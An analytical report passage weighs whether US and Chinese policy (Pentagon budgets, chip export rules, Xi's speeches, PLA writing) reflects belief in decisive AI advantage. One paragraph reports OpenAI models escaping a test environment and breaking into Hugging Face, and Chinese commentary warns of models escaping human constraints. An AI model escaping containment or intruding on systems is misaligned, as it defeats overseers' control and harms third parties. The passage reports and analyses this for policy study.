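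### What the Pentagon asked for

The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $102.5 billion for "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy", or 7.1 per cent of the whole request. The first four rows of the table add up to that sum, and the last three are for comparison.

| Purpose | Request ($ billion) | Share of $1,450 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Drones and autonomy | 53.6 | 3.7% |
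| Government-owned AI infrastructure | 46.0 | 3.2% |
| AI-enabled deterrence (classified) | 2.4 | 0.2% |
| Projects from the January AI strategy | 0.5 | 0.03% |
| Nuclear forces | 71.4 | 4.9% |
| Critical minerals (mandatory money) | 48.7 | 3.4% |
| Munitions (mandatory money) | 47.0 | 3.2% |

The nuclear figure comes from *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request* (Liang, 2026) and covers both parts of the Pentagon's budget. Without the drones, the AI lines come to $48.9 billion. The true total must be higher, because many other programmes include some AI. A government would not request this much unless it thought AI very important. But it requested almost the same amount for critical minerals such as rare earths, which nobody expects to decide a war, so the size of the AI request does not show that the government expects AI to decide one.

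Most of the drone money would go to hardware and its upkeep. The Pentagon wants $16.9 billion to buy uncrewed vehicles and encourage companies to build more, $14.4 billion for defences against enemy drones, and $13.5 billion for logistics. Only $4.5 billion, about 8 per cent, is for software and testing to let drones work together. The remaining $4.3 billion would train people and units to use them.

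The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) would manage this effort. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* puts the group's full request at $54.6 billion, the $53.6 billion of mandatory money plus $1 billion from the base budget. DAWG received $225.9 million the year before, so its budget would grow about 240-fold. The group absorbed Replicator, a Biden-era programme to buy thousands of drones cheap enough to lose, mainly for use in the Pacific.

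So steep a rise suggests that officials changed their minds about something, but it was probably about drones. The Pentagon attributes the plan to lessons from recent wars, in which both sides had drones and kept adapting to each other's. It also wants to spend more than a quarter of the money on stopping other people's drones, which makes sense only if it expects rivals to have good ones. (A general who called DAWG's work "an incremental capability" meant that the Pentagon would buy in small batches as the technology changed. He was not judging how much drones matter in war.)

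The $46.0 billion for AI infrastructure would pay for computing centres, many of them government-owned. Discussion of the budget has also included a figure of $29.5 billion for an "AI Arsenal". The Pentagon's description of the $46.0 billion does not show whether it includes the $29.5 billion, so adding the two could count the same computers twice.

If the Pentagon has a programme to overcome a rival's nuclear forces with AI, the $2.4 billion budget line for AI-enabled deterrence is an obvious place to fund it. The Pentagon has said publicly only that the line will "accelerate disruptive capabilities". The sum is about a thirtieth of what the Pentagon wants for nuclear forces. It could pay for serious research, but hardly for the fleet of sensors and missiles that a disarming strike would need. Other secret budgets may contain more money for such a programme.

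The projects in Hegseth's January strategy would receive an extra $0.5 billion, less than the $650 million requested for one hospital ship, though they may also draw on other funds. The Pentagon says it will use the extra money to automate work in cyber operations, intelligence reporting, manufacturing and maintenance. AI is not among the seven headings under which the Pentagon announced the budget's highlights, although "Drone Dominance" and "Maritime Dominance" are.

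### What Congress had provided by December

By early December 2026, Congress had enacted none of the $350 billion. Liang reports that Mitch McConnell, who chairs the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, was already expressing doubts in April, when he said that the regular budget was the right way to pay for the armed forces. In July, House Republicans proposed a reconciliation framework with $60 billion for defence, about a sixth of what the administration wanted. *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"* (Mesa, 2026) reports that the House adopted the accompanying budget resolution by two votes and that the Senate did not vote on one before the November elections.

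The Democrats won those elections and will take control of Congress in January, so Trump urged Republicans to pass the full sum immediately. Rainey's *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package* (2026) quotes Hegseth as telling reporters that he needed $350 billion "at a minimum". A week later, Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said a bill of that size was "not going to happen". Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) quotes him as saying that any smaller bill would have to fill the hole left by operations in Venezuela and Iran.

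Senate appropriators tried to save part of the request by moving nearly $69 billion of it into their draft of the regular budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*, lists $47.2 billion for additional munitions, about what the Pentagon had sought in mandatory funding. They added $3 billion for DAWG, less than 6 per cent of the mandatory funding sought for it. The summary opens with a list of the bill's main investments, which includes munitions, drones, shipbuilding and alliances but not AI.

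Lawmakers evidently cared more about replacing missiles than about buying computers, though some also objected to how the spending was funded. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that progress depends on steady increases, not "one-time infusions of cash alone." A senator could fully agree with Hegseth's strategy and still object to funding it this way.

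Even that draft had not become law. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported on 30 November that neither chamber had finished its annual spending bills and that a stopgap was funding the government until 11 December. A stopgap generally keeps spending at existing levels, which for DAWG means roughly last year's $225.9 million. On 3 December the Senate's Republican leader took a procedural step towards another stopgap attached to the annual defence policy bill. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026), in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*, describe negotiations over money to replenish munitions and over limits on operations against Iran.

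The administration put the money for AI infrastructure in the mandatory request, which Congress might never pass. Liang found only small additions for nuclear weapons there, so most of the nuclear money is in the regular budget, which Congress passes in some form every year. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, explained that mandatory money suits one-time increases and fast-changing technology because the department has longer to spend it. He also said that the department had put many high priorities in the mandatory request, and the Golden Dome missile shield is among them. Even so, a government that thought its survival depended on building AI first would have been taking a serious risk by funding it this way.

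### Computing centres and commercial models

The $46.0 billion request is the best American evidence so far that the state wants to fund or control frontier development itself. In January, Hegseth planned to rely on private investment for computing power. Three months later, the Pentagon asked for government-owned machines to build "enduring strategic advantage".

The size of the Pentagon's $46 billion request fits more than one explanation. The request for a single year exceeds the total cost of the Manhattan Project, which was about $2 billion at the time, or somewhat more than $30 billion in today's money. But it is far less than the roughly $200 billion in capital investments that Amazon told investors in February 2026 it expected to make that year, mostly for AI and cloud computing. Spending $46 billion would make the Pentagon a large owner of computers but still leave it well behind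 the leading companies.

The plan looks more like an effort to run AI throughout the armed forces than an effort to build a superintelligence. The Pentagon complains that its offices waste money by buying AI chips piecemeal. It wants a shared backbone, regional computing centres, some operations alongside the commands that would fight a war, and containers of processors for use in the field. A project to train the world's most powerful model would concentrate its chips in a few places, whereas chips in a container near the front are for running models already trained.

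However, the regional centres are to support a "strategic training core", which could mean that the government intends to train its own models. The phrase may instead refer to adapting commercial models to secret data, which companies cannot hold on their own servers. The published description mentions no research team, capability target or plan to take over a laboratory. But if Congress paid for the machines, a later administration could use them to train a frontier model.

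The Pentagon currently buys its models from companies. Besides the commercial chatbots on GenAI.mil, it reached agreements in May 2026 with eight technology companies, including OpenAI and Google, to use their AI on classified networks. Having eight suppliers protects a buyer if one fails or raises its prices, and it is a sensible way to buy a product that several firms make about equally well. The arrangement would be odd if officials expected one of the eight to gain the power to dominate the world, though they might reply that nobody knows which company will win and that contracts with all of them are a cheap way to be close to the winner.

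The dispute with Anthropic tested how much control the Pentagon wanted. Despite Hegseth's "any lawful use" rule, the company refused in February 2026 to let the armed forces use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Officials threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government compel companies to supply it. They also threatened to name Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage American systems.

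These threats were contradictory, because compelling Anthropic to supply the government implied that the government could not do without the company, while expelling it implied that the government could not trust it. Hegseth chose to expel Anthropic, which challenged the decision in court. The Pentagon later softened its order.

The Pentagon was determined that no supplier should decide how it fights, a concern that also appears throughout NSPM-11. That is compatible with a belief in decisive advantage, since a state would not want a company's terms of service to govern a decisive weapon. But officials who held that belief would have had a strong reason to use the Defense Production Act, or at least to keep working with one of the country's best AI laboratories. The Pentagon instead excluded Anthropic, treating its models as replaceable with a competitor's. Officials may also have acted out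 of anger, and the dispute may reveal more about Hegseth's view of contractors than about his view of AI.

So the United States has moved towards owning the computers, but private investors still pay for frontier development and private companies still control it.

### The forces that AI might make obsolete

The Pentagon is seeking more money for nuclear forces rather than cutting back on submarines and missiles to fund AI. Its request is 15 per cent above the previous year's, according to Liang, because new weapons are entering full production.

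The Columbia class, the Navy's next ballistic-missile submarine, is the most telling case. The administration requested $16.1 billion for it, up from $9.6 billion the year before. The Navy expects to receive the first boat by the end of 2028 and to spend $146.4 billion building twelve, which should serve into the 2080s. In April a Pentagon official told Congress that the department might buy three more. Admiral Richard Correll, who commands American nuclear forces, said in March that more launchers at sea would be very beneficial.

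The other programmes show the same confidence. The Navy is extending the life of its Trident missile for a second time. The Air Force plans to buy at least 100 B-21 bombers, and the admiral who commands US forces in the Pacific wants 200. Spending on Sentinel, the new land-based missile, would fall from $5.0 billion to $4.6 billion, but that programme has run over budget and the Air Force has restructured it. Liang does not link the reduction to AI.

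The administration's decision to increase the order for submarines that will be at sea for half a century is easier to explain if officials expect nuclear deterrence to work in the 2070s much as it does now. Someone who held the strong belief could still defend these purchases on the grounds that, if the United States builds the decisive AI first, Russian and Chinese submarines will become easy to find while American ones remain useful until a rival catches up. Navies also defend their submarines fiercely in any budget. Neither point explains why the administration would increase the order.

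The Pentagon asked for $17.5 billion of mandatory funding for homeland defence, nearly all of it for Golden Dome, a shield meant to protect the country from missiles launched by "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". If the shield worked against a full attack by Russia or China, it would remove much of their ability to retaliate, which is the hardest part of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The request may therefore mean that some in Washington want to escape nuclear retaliation. But the published plan relies on sensors and interceptors in space and gives AI no special role.

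### Chip controls from 2022 to 2025

American companies design the best chips for training AI models, so the United States can withhold them from China. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including advanced chips, and that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough.

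Three weeks later, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia, the leading American designer, responded with chips for the Chinese market that fell just under the limits. The department restricted those chips too a year later, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The controls cost American companies a good deal of business, and the Biden administration accepted the loss.

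In its last days, the Biden administration also tried to control the models themselves. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. Companies would have needed permission to send such a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, to a broad set of countries. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model, so a government that believed the model would give it a decisive advantage would want to guard the weights above all. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, and never enforced it.

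The new administration was more willing to bargain. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with the earlier limits. It reversed that decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue from these sales. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended the sales by saying that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". He was describing AI as a market in which the seller gains influence over the buyer.

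### Selling the H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security made the larger concession in January 2026, in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Until then, officials had presumed they would refuse any application to sell China a chip as powerful as Nvidia's H200. Under the new policy, they consider each application on its merits if the chip scores below 21,000 on an official scale of processing performance, more than four times the main limit of 4,800 in 2023.

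The government attached several conditions. The seller must show that the exports will not delay American customers' orders. An American laboratory must test the chips before export, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely. Shipments to China of a given chip, such as the H200, may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States, so China can receive at most a third of the two countries' combined total.

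Trump imposed a 25 per cent duty on such chips the same day, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. It applies to chips made abroad that pass through the United States. Since the export rule requires testing on American soil, an H200 made in Taiwan would have to enter the United States on its way to China, and the government would collect the duty.

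Washington offered China large numbers of chips, the input China finds hardest to replace, in return for a duty. It is hard to believe that a government would do this if it feared a decisive Chinese lead. China also had bargaining power, because it dominates the processing of rare earths, which American weapons need, and had restricted their export during the 2025 trade dispute. The Pentagon takes this weakness seriously enough to want $48.7 billion for critical minerals. A state might reasonably trade an ordinary technical edge for secure mineral supplies, but not a technology that would let a rival dominate it.

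There are strategic arguments for the sales. The United States kept its newest chips for itself and its partners, and the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the conditions on the sales were meant to stop China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's. Officials might also have thought that Chinese companies would otherwise buy from Huawei and help it improve. Someone who believed in a decisive advantage could accept these arguments, but only if they were very confident that America's lead would keep growing, because in the dominance doctrine even a small lead can become permanent, and half a million good chips might be enough to change which country leads.

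The evidence here is the US government's permission to sell H200s to China, because the number Chinese companies received also depended on Beijing, which has its own reasons to limit purchases of American chips.

### The tightening of November 2026

The January policy allowed Chinese companies to apply for H200s to use in China, but officials would still by default refuse the same chips to a Chinese company's data centre in, say, Malaysia. In May the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that Chinese companies needed licences wherever they were located. A Chinese company could avoid needing a licence by renting computing power from a foreign data centre that had bought the chips legally.

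The government moved to stop that in November with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to supply overseas data centres that rent significant amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. They also need one for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

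The rule's stated purpose is to make it harder for Chinese companies to train "advanced SI models" (SI is the government's new name for AI). It exempts the systems that online shops and social networks use to recommend products and posts, because they "do not pose the same national security threat". So officials distinguish between AI in general and the frontier models that might bring military power. They were also willing to inconvenience five friendly or neutral countries, and to threaten import restrictions against any country that tolerates evasion.

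But the timing suggests other motives as well. The rule came days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in a scandal involving Megaspeed, a large buyer of Nvidia chips that American officials were investigating over possible diversion to China. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to that scandal. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) notes that the government skipped the usual public comment period. The government also acted in the week that Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping, when it could use a new restriction in negotiations.

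The administration was divided, too. According to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had challenged Lutnick earlier that month in the White House Situation Room. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Departments rarely credit others for their own regulations, and Commerce may have wanted people to know that the rule was not its idea.

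The rule's main provisions leave the January policy on H200s in place. A Chinese laboratory that can no longer easily rent advanced American chips in Malaysia may still apply to buy some for use in China. The Biden administration gave up sales to keep chips from China, which is at least consistent with a fear of a decisive Chinese lead. The Trump administration has tightened and relaxed the controls depending on the payment it could get, the latest scandal and which department had prevailed in internal disputes.

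## China: the Communist Party leadership and economic planning

Chinese officials study the exact wording of the leadership's plans and speeches and repeat it in their own documents, so the wording is good evidence of what the Communist Party wants done. Most foreign readers depend on translations, and a translator's choice of adjective can make an economic goal sound like a bid for supremacy. In the original Chinese, Xi Jinping and his planners have mostly described AI as a source of economic growth and a field where China must not fall behind. In 2026 they also put more stress on the danger that people might lose control of it.

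### What Xi told the Politburo

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017 to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The planners also wanted a "first-mover advantage", according to the translation quoted in American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*. The Chinese term, 先发优势, literally means the advantage of setting out first, and business writers use it for the benefits of entering a market early.

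In October 2018 Xi held a study session on AI for the Politburo, the two dozen or so officials at the top of the Party. An expert lectures at these sessions, and Xi then tells his colleagues what to do. At this one he described AI as a way of winning the 主动权 in global competition in science and technology. The word means the initiative, as in chess, where the player who has it makes threats that the opponent has to answer, but has not yet won. CCTV, the state broadcaster, was still repeating the line in July 2026, in *新思想引领新征程* (2026).

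Xi returned to the subject in April 2025, three months after DeepSeek's model had surprised Washington. He told the Politburo to 占领先机、赢得优势, which Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, translates as "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025). But 先机 means an early opening, from 先 ("early" or "ahead") and 机 ("opportunity"), and nothing in the phrase corresponds to "decisive". "The advantage" also suggests a single prize that only one country can hold, but Chinese has no articles, and Xi could equally have meant "an advantage" or "advantages". Elsewhere in the article, Johnson translates the same phrase as "gaining the upper hand and securing an advantage", which could describe any competition.

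Xi could have used 决定性 if he had wanted to say "decisive". He used it in July 2026, when he told the Politburo that the armed forces should make "decisive progress" towards modernisation over the next five years, according to Xinhua's *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十七次集体学习时强调* (2026). Even there, it described a milestone in a plan. The original gives little support for the idea that Xi held the dominance doctrine, though an American official who had read only "decisive opportunity" could reasonably think he did.

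State media headlined the April 2025 session with an instruction to officials to be self-reliant and to 突出应用导向 (literally, "give prominence to an orientation towards applications"). This emphasis is closer to Jeffrey Ding's argument about diffusion than to a race for superintelligence.

### AI Plus and the Five-Year Plan

The State Council turned this orientation into targets in August 2025 with a policy called AI Plus. It wanted AI to spread through six areas, including science, industry and public administration, with adoption reaching 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The policy came a month after the US AI Action Plan, but American Affairs found that it mentions neither the United States nor competition. The council predicted a 生产力革命性跃迁, a "revolutionary leap in productive forces". "Productive forces" is Karl Marx's term for labour, tools and technology, and Chinese leaders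 have used it for decades when they talk about economic growth, so the phrase is less dramatic than it sounds in English.

In January 2026 the industry ministry and eight other agencies set more detailed targets for factories. By 2027 they want three to five general-purpose industrial models in use, a thousand industrial AI agents, and 500 demonstration sites in industries such as steel and cars.

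The Five-Year Plan that China's legislature approved in March 2026 mentions AI more than fifty times, nearly five times as often as the 2021 plan. MERICS, a German research institute on China, reads the plan as making AI the leading driver of productivity and a major source of national competitiveness. One short passage also calls for exploring ways to develop 通用人工智能. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* quotes this term in translation as "Artificial General Intelligence".

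That translation is disputable because 通用 literally means "general use". The State Council used the same term in 2017, in a passage about mathematical models, and many readers took it to mean general-purpose AI. Qian argues that this reading no longer fits the new plan, whose next sentence deals separately with general-purpose large models, 通用大模型. This is a good argument, but the word is still ambiguous. In July 2026 a writer on the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, used 通用人工智能 for the AGI that Elon Musk fears will escape human control. In November the same website called AI a 通用 disruptive technology, where it can only mean "general-purpose".

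It is also unclear how much weight the passage deserves. In an online discussion, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, one participant argued that it commits the state more than the 2017 plan did, because provincial leaders usually win promotion by delivering a Five-Year Plan's priorities. Another pointed out that the 140-page document gives AGI less than half a sentence. The verb "explore" is also weak, since it allows officials to experiment but gives them no target to meet. By contrast, the same plan calls for "extraordinary measures" on semiconductors.

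### Is China racing to AGI?

Johnson thinks that AGI has become a top priority, and that foreigners miss this because they see only the spread of applications. He says the Party pursues adoption and frontier research together, because adoption brings growth and political support while breakthroughs give China its own AGI. He cites several official projects. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence to build agents with core human mental abilities. In 2023 the city published measures that included "exploring new paths toward AGI", and national planners used almost the same words three years later. Anhui province had a three-year plan for general AI, and Shanghai announced an AGI programme in April 2025.

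Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, takes the opposite view. Chan (2026) told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want AI as a general-purpose technology that will boost many industries, and that AGI is not their goal. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products such as cars and robots. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, published in 2025, goes further, arguing that the AGI race is between American companies, which use the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify it. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, adds that Chinese officials want uses of AI that they can monitor and steer.

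Some of Johnson's evidence is weaker than it looks. Inner Mongolia and Anhui both hosted national competitions for *applications* of 通用人工智能 (AGI) in December 2023. AGI did not exist then, so the organisers must have meant the language models that companies were already selling. Johnson also concludes that AGI had become part of national industrial strategy by June 2025, because the industry ministry discussed 通用大模型 at a meeting that month. But that term refers to general-purpose large models, which the Five-Year Plan later treated separately from AGI. The Beijing institute is better evidence, because its mission is human-like intelligence. But governments fund research institutes for many distant goals, such as nuclear fusion, without believing that a rival is about to reach them first.

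The sceptics' argument also has a weakness, because heavy spending on adoption doesn't show that a government is indifferent to the frontier. It could want both. In 2026 an article in The Wire China described two strong new Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, as a shock to anyone who thought that Chinese laboratories had given up on the frontier. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning that it is interested in AGI but hasn't organised its policy around it. American Affairs concludes that the central government has not settled on one approach and is allowing several to proceed. These descriptions fit the official texts better than the views at either extreme of the debate.

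Even a government that badly wanted AGI might not expect it to give a decisive advantage. Many leading Chinese scientists believe that machines will reach human-level intelligence only by acting in the physical world and learning from the results. One of them, Zheng Nanning, gave the lecture at the Politburo's April 2025 session. If AGI has to learn through robots in factories and homes, it will probably arrive slowly and visibly, without the sudden leap that the dominance doctrine requires.

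Self-interest may have shaped this theory. China has plenty of factories but too few advanced chips, so its researchers have good reason to favour a route to AGI that needs robots more than computing power. Americans have the opposite incentive, as Qian notes. Chinese companies are also automating AI research. In February 2026 MiniMax said that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. By November the leaders of Chinese AI companies were discussing self-improvement openly, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), and the laboratory Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". If these efforts succeed, the Party leadership may come to think that a small lead can grow quickly, though this view does not yet appear in its published plans.

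### Whether company leaders speak for the state

In a September 2025 speech, Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming (Eddie Wu), said that AGI was certain to arrive and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. Chan's essay *Does China care about AGI?*, reproduced by Personal Learnings, shows that Wu used the term AGI as Silicon Valley does, to mean a system with human-level general abilities that would go on to improve itself. Johnson treats the speech as a sign that the Party-state now considers general intelligence attainable and necessary.

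The promise of superintelligence by Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, is weak evidence that the Party leadership shares his goal. Alibaba is a listed company that sells cloud computing, and Wu has a commercial reason to promise superintelligence to investors, because he wants them to pay for data centres. The Party does have power over such companies. In 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, days after its founder criticised them in public. Wu would therefore be unlikely to announce a goal that the leadership opposed. But the leadership may tolerate a company's ambition without sharing it, as Washington does with OpenAI.

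Chinese executives also disagree with one another. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, has said that China is concerned with using AI to solve practical development problems, while the American pursuit of AGI is about answering philosophical questions. Huawei leads the national effort on chips and is at least as close to the state as Alibaba is. Because leaders of such companies disagree, their statements do not establish what Beijing believes.

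### Where the money goes

China's public spending on AI is large and widely scattered. The National AI Industry Investment Fund started with 60 billion yuan (about $8.2 billion) and expects provinces to add money. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China announced plans for 1 trillion yuan of financing for the whole AI supply chain. The key targets of a separate $138 billion state venture-capital fund include robotics. Some of these sums may overlap, and part of the money is loans, so adding them up would not give a reliable total.

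The American private sector spends far more. According to Chan, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest $650 billion in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each. Alibaba, one of China's biggest spenders on AI, planned about $53 billion over three years, or roughly $18 billion a year. The four American companies would spend the equivalent of the starting capital of China's national AI fund in under five days. If a government believed that the first country to reach superintelligence would dominate the others, it would surely try to close such a gap, at least by concentrating the resources it had.

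Beijing has instead spread the money through its provinces. Many cities issue vouchers that pay 30 to 60 per cent of what a company spends on renting computers to train AI. Hangzhou, the home of both DeepSeek and Alibaba, gives a company 1 million yuan for making a model open source and 5 million yuan for a product that manufacturers or heavy industry can use. The central government has also planned eight computing hubs, several of them in western provinces with cheap power and land. One is in Guizhou, where American Affairs estimates that more than fifty data centres together have the capacity of about 47,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is around a quarter of the computing power at a single xAI site in Memphis.

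In July 2025 Xi complained about the duplication, asking whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. He treated AI as one industry among several, and state radio's guide to the Politburo's recent study sessions, *看图学习·向新之翼* (China National Radio, 2026), likewise lists it beside basic research and quantum technology. Someone who thought AI decisive might also object to duplication, in order to gather scarce chips in one place, but no published plan since Xi's remarks has created a single national project to build AGI.

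The United States also leaves frontier development mostly to companies, so neither government meets the test of directly funding or controlling it. The test is less informative for China, because the Party can instruct a private laboratory without owning it.

### Chips

Beijing has pursued semiconductors with an urgency that its AI policy lacks. Chan calls the drive for self-sufficiency "Manhattan Project-like" and dates its acceleration to two rounds of American controls, the first against Huawei under Trump and the second under Biden in 2022 and 2023. Before 2023, Nvidia had at least 90 per cent of the Chinese market for AI chips. In 2025 Chinese designs made up 41 per cent of it, and about half of those came from Huawei. Huawei was aiming to make 750,000 of its latest chip in 2026, and Cambricon, a smaller rival, planned to make 500,000 chips.

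Each of these chips is still much weaker than Nvidia's best, and Chinese factories struggle to produce them. The factories cannot buy extreme-ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits and are made only by the Dutch company ASML, so they use older equipment and discard more of the chips they make. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet machine, but commercial use is probably years away.

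A state preparing for a decisive contest would want its own chips, but so would any country after a foreign government cut off its largest technology company. Beijing's response to the American offer of H200 chips in January 2026 is better evidence of which motive applies. Chinese laboratories wanted more advanced chips, but Beijing restricted the imports to protect the market for Chinese chips, as Brookings explains.

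The restriction hindered Chinese AI development. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes the shortage of computing power as "a managed condition rather than a crisis", but also reports that laboratories were spending engineers' time on adapting their models to domestic chips. Beijing accepted slower progress at the frontier in return for a more secure chip supply later. That would be reckless for a government that expected the winner of the AI race to emerge within two or three years and then dominate the others.

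Limiting imports of H200 chips would make sense for a leadership that expected a long competition. It might also suit one that thought AI would be decisive in the 2030s, since Washington could cut off the chips when China most needed them. The limits are therefore strong evidence that China's leaders do not expect a decisive lead soon, but much weaker evidence about whether they expect one later.

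### The warnings of 2026

Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, a few months after frontier models' ability to find software flaws had alarmed Washington. *Xi Jinping warns against creating 'new historical injustices' in AI era* (Ma, 2026) interprets his attendance as a move to raise AI from a technology priority to a central part of geopolitical strategy.

Early in the speech, Xi placed AI in a line of technological revolutions that ran from the steam engine through electricity to the internet, all general-purpose technologies. He said that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country", according to the official English version, *Full text* (Xi, 2026). He offered developing countries 5,000 training places and promoted a new international AI organisation headquartered in Shanghai. He also warned against creating "new historical injustice". Analysts quoted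 in CNA's *Xi Jinping warns of 'new historical injustice' in AI* (2026) linked this phrase to China's account of its own past, in which it missed earlier technological revolutions and suffered badly as a result.

The steam engine is a less reassuring comparison in China than elsewhere. In the Opium War of 1839 to 1842, British steam gunboats helped to defeat the Qing empire, and foreign powers forced unequal treaties on it for decades afterwards. Britain's advantage came from industrialising first, over several generations, rather than from any single invention. A Chinese leader can therefore regard AI as a general-purpose technology and still believe that a country which falls far enough behind may be unable to resist coercion by another. This fear would explain much of the urgency in Chinese policy even if China's leaders do not hold the dominance doctrine.

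Xi emphasized the risk of loss of control in the speech and wanted AI to remain under human control at all times. Near the end of the Chinese text, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话* (2026), he said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly governments must improve measures to 防范失控, literally "guard against loss of control". He then urged further cooperation and did not suggest slowing AI development.

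Within days, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. *Qiushi*'s website responded by publishing *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who will take the blame if AI gets out of control?") (Zhong, 2026). Zhong treated loss of control as a real risk, explaining Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that covers the Earth in paper clips, but blamed the incident on America's market-led approach and rejected any halt to development. On 30 July the Politburo still told officials to press on with AI Plus, and to improve the governance of AI (People's Daily, *此行间*, 2026).

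Chinese statements about superintelligence remained cautious. When Trump renamed AI "super intelligence" in September, the Chinese foreign ministry said that it respected the American term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). This was diplomatic courtesy during a summit and shows little about what Beijing expects the technology to do. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) summarises an essay in which the scholar Jiang Yuhao argued that a new name could not hide how little AI had done for productivity outside the technology industry.

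The strongest language appeared in *Qiushi* itself in mid-November. A summary on the journal's website, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that during a 智能爆发, AI might develop goals that people did not intend and even threaten human survival. Translators usually write "intelligence explosion", the term for AI that rapidly improves itself, but 爆发 means an eruption or outburst, and some Chinese readers take the phrase more loosely. Matt Sheehan, an American specialist on Chinese AI policy, called the article the strongest statement on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs, who also cautions that it may express the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

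If the leadership does share that view, it has moved towards the extinction doctrine and has reason to distrust a Chinese breakthrough as well as to fear an American one. The same *Qiushi* summary criticises the fact that a few rich countries have 87 per cent of the world's large models, so it addresses who has AI as well as whether anyone can control it. It does not claim that the leading country could overpower the rest.

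### What secrecy hides

This section relies entirely on texts that the Party chose to publish. Xinhua reported that Politburo members listened to a lecture and then held a discussion at the July 2026 study session on defence, but it did not report what they said in the discussion. The Party has not released what Zheng told the Politburo about AGI in April 2025, or what Xi's colleagues asked him. These texts also include no intelligence assessment of the American laboratories and no account of what Xi heard from his advisers before he met Trump.

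The state could also reserve a share of Huawei's chips for a secret project, though a training centre large enough to rival the American ones would need a lot of electricity and would be hard to hide from satellites. A change of belief would be much easier to hide. If the leadership had concluded that the United States was close to a decisive advantage, it would gain little by saying so and frightening its own public. It would probably call for open sharing of AI, human control and a larger role for the United Nations, as Xi did in Shanghai.

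## China: the People's Liberation Army

Officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) debate AI in PLA newspapers and journals, often more openly than the Party's leaders do. They expect 智能化战争, usually translated as "intelligentized warfare," in which AI is used throughout sensing, command and weapons. Most describe it as a stage that every major army will reach, and the PLA's published purchases are consistent with that view. But one January 2025 article urged readers to prepare for a surprise attack by a rival's AGI.

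### From machines to networks to algorithms

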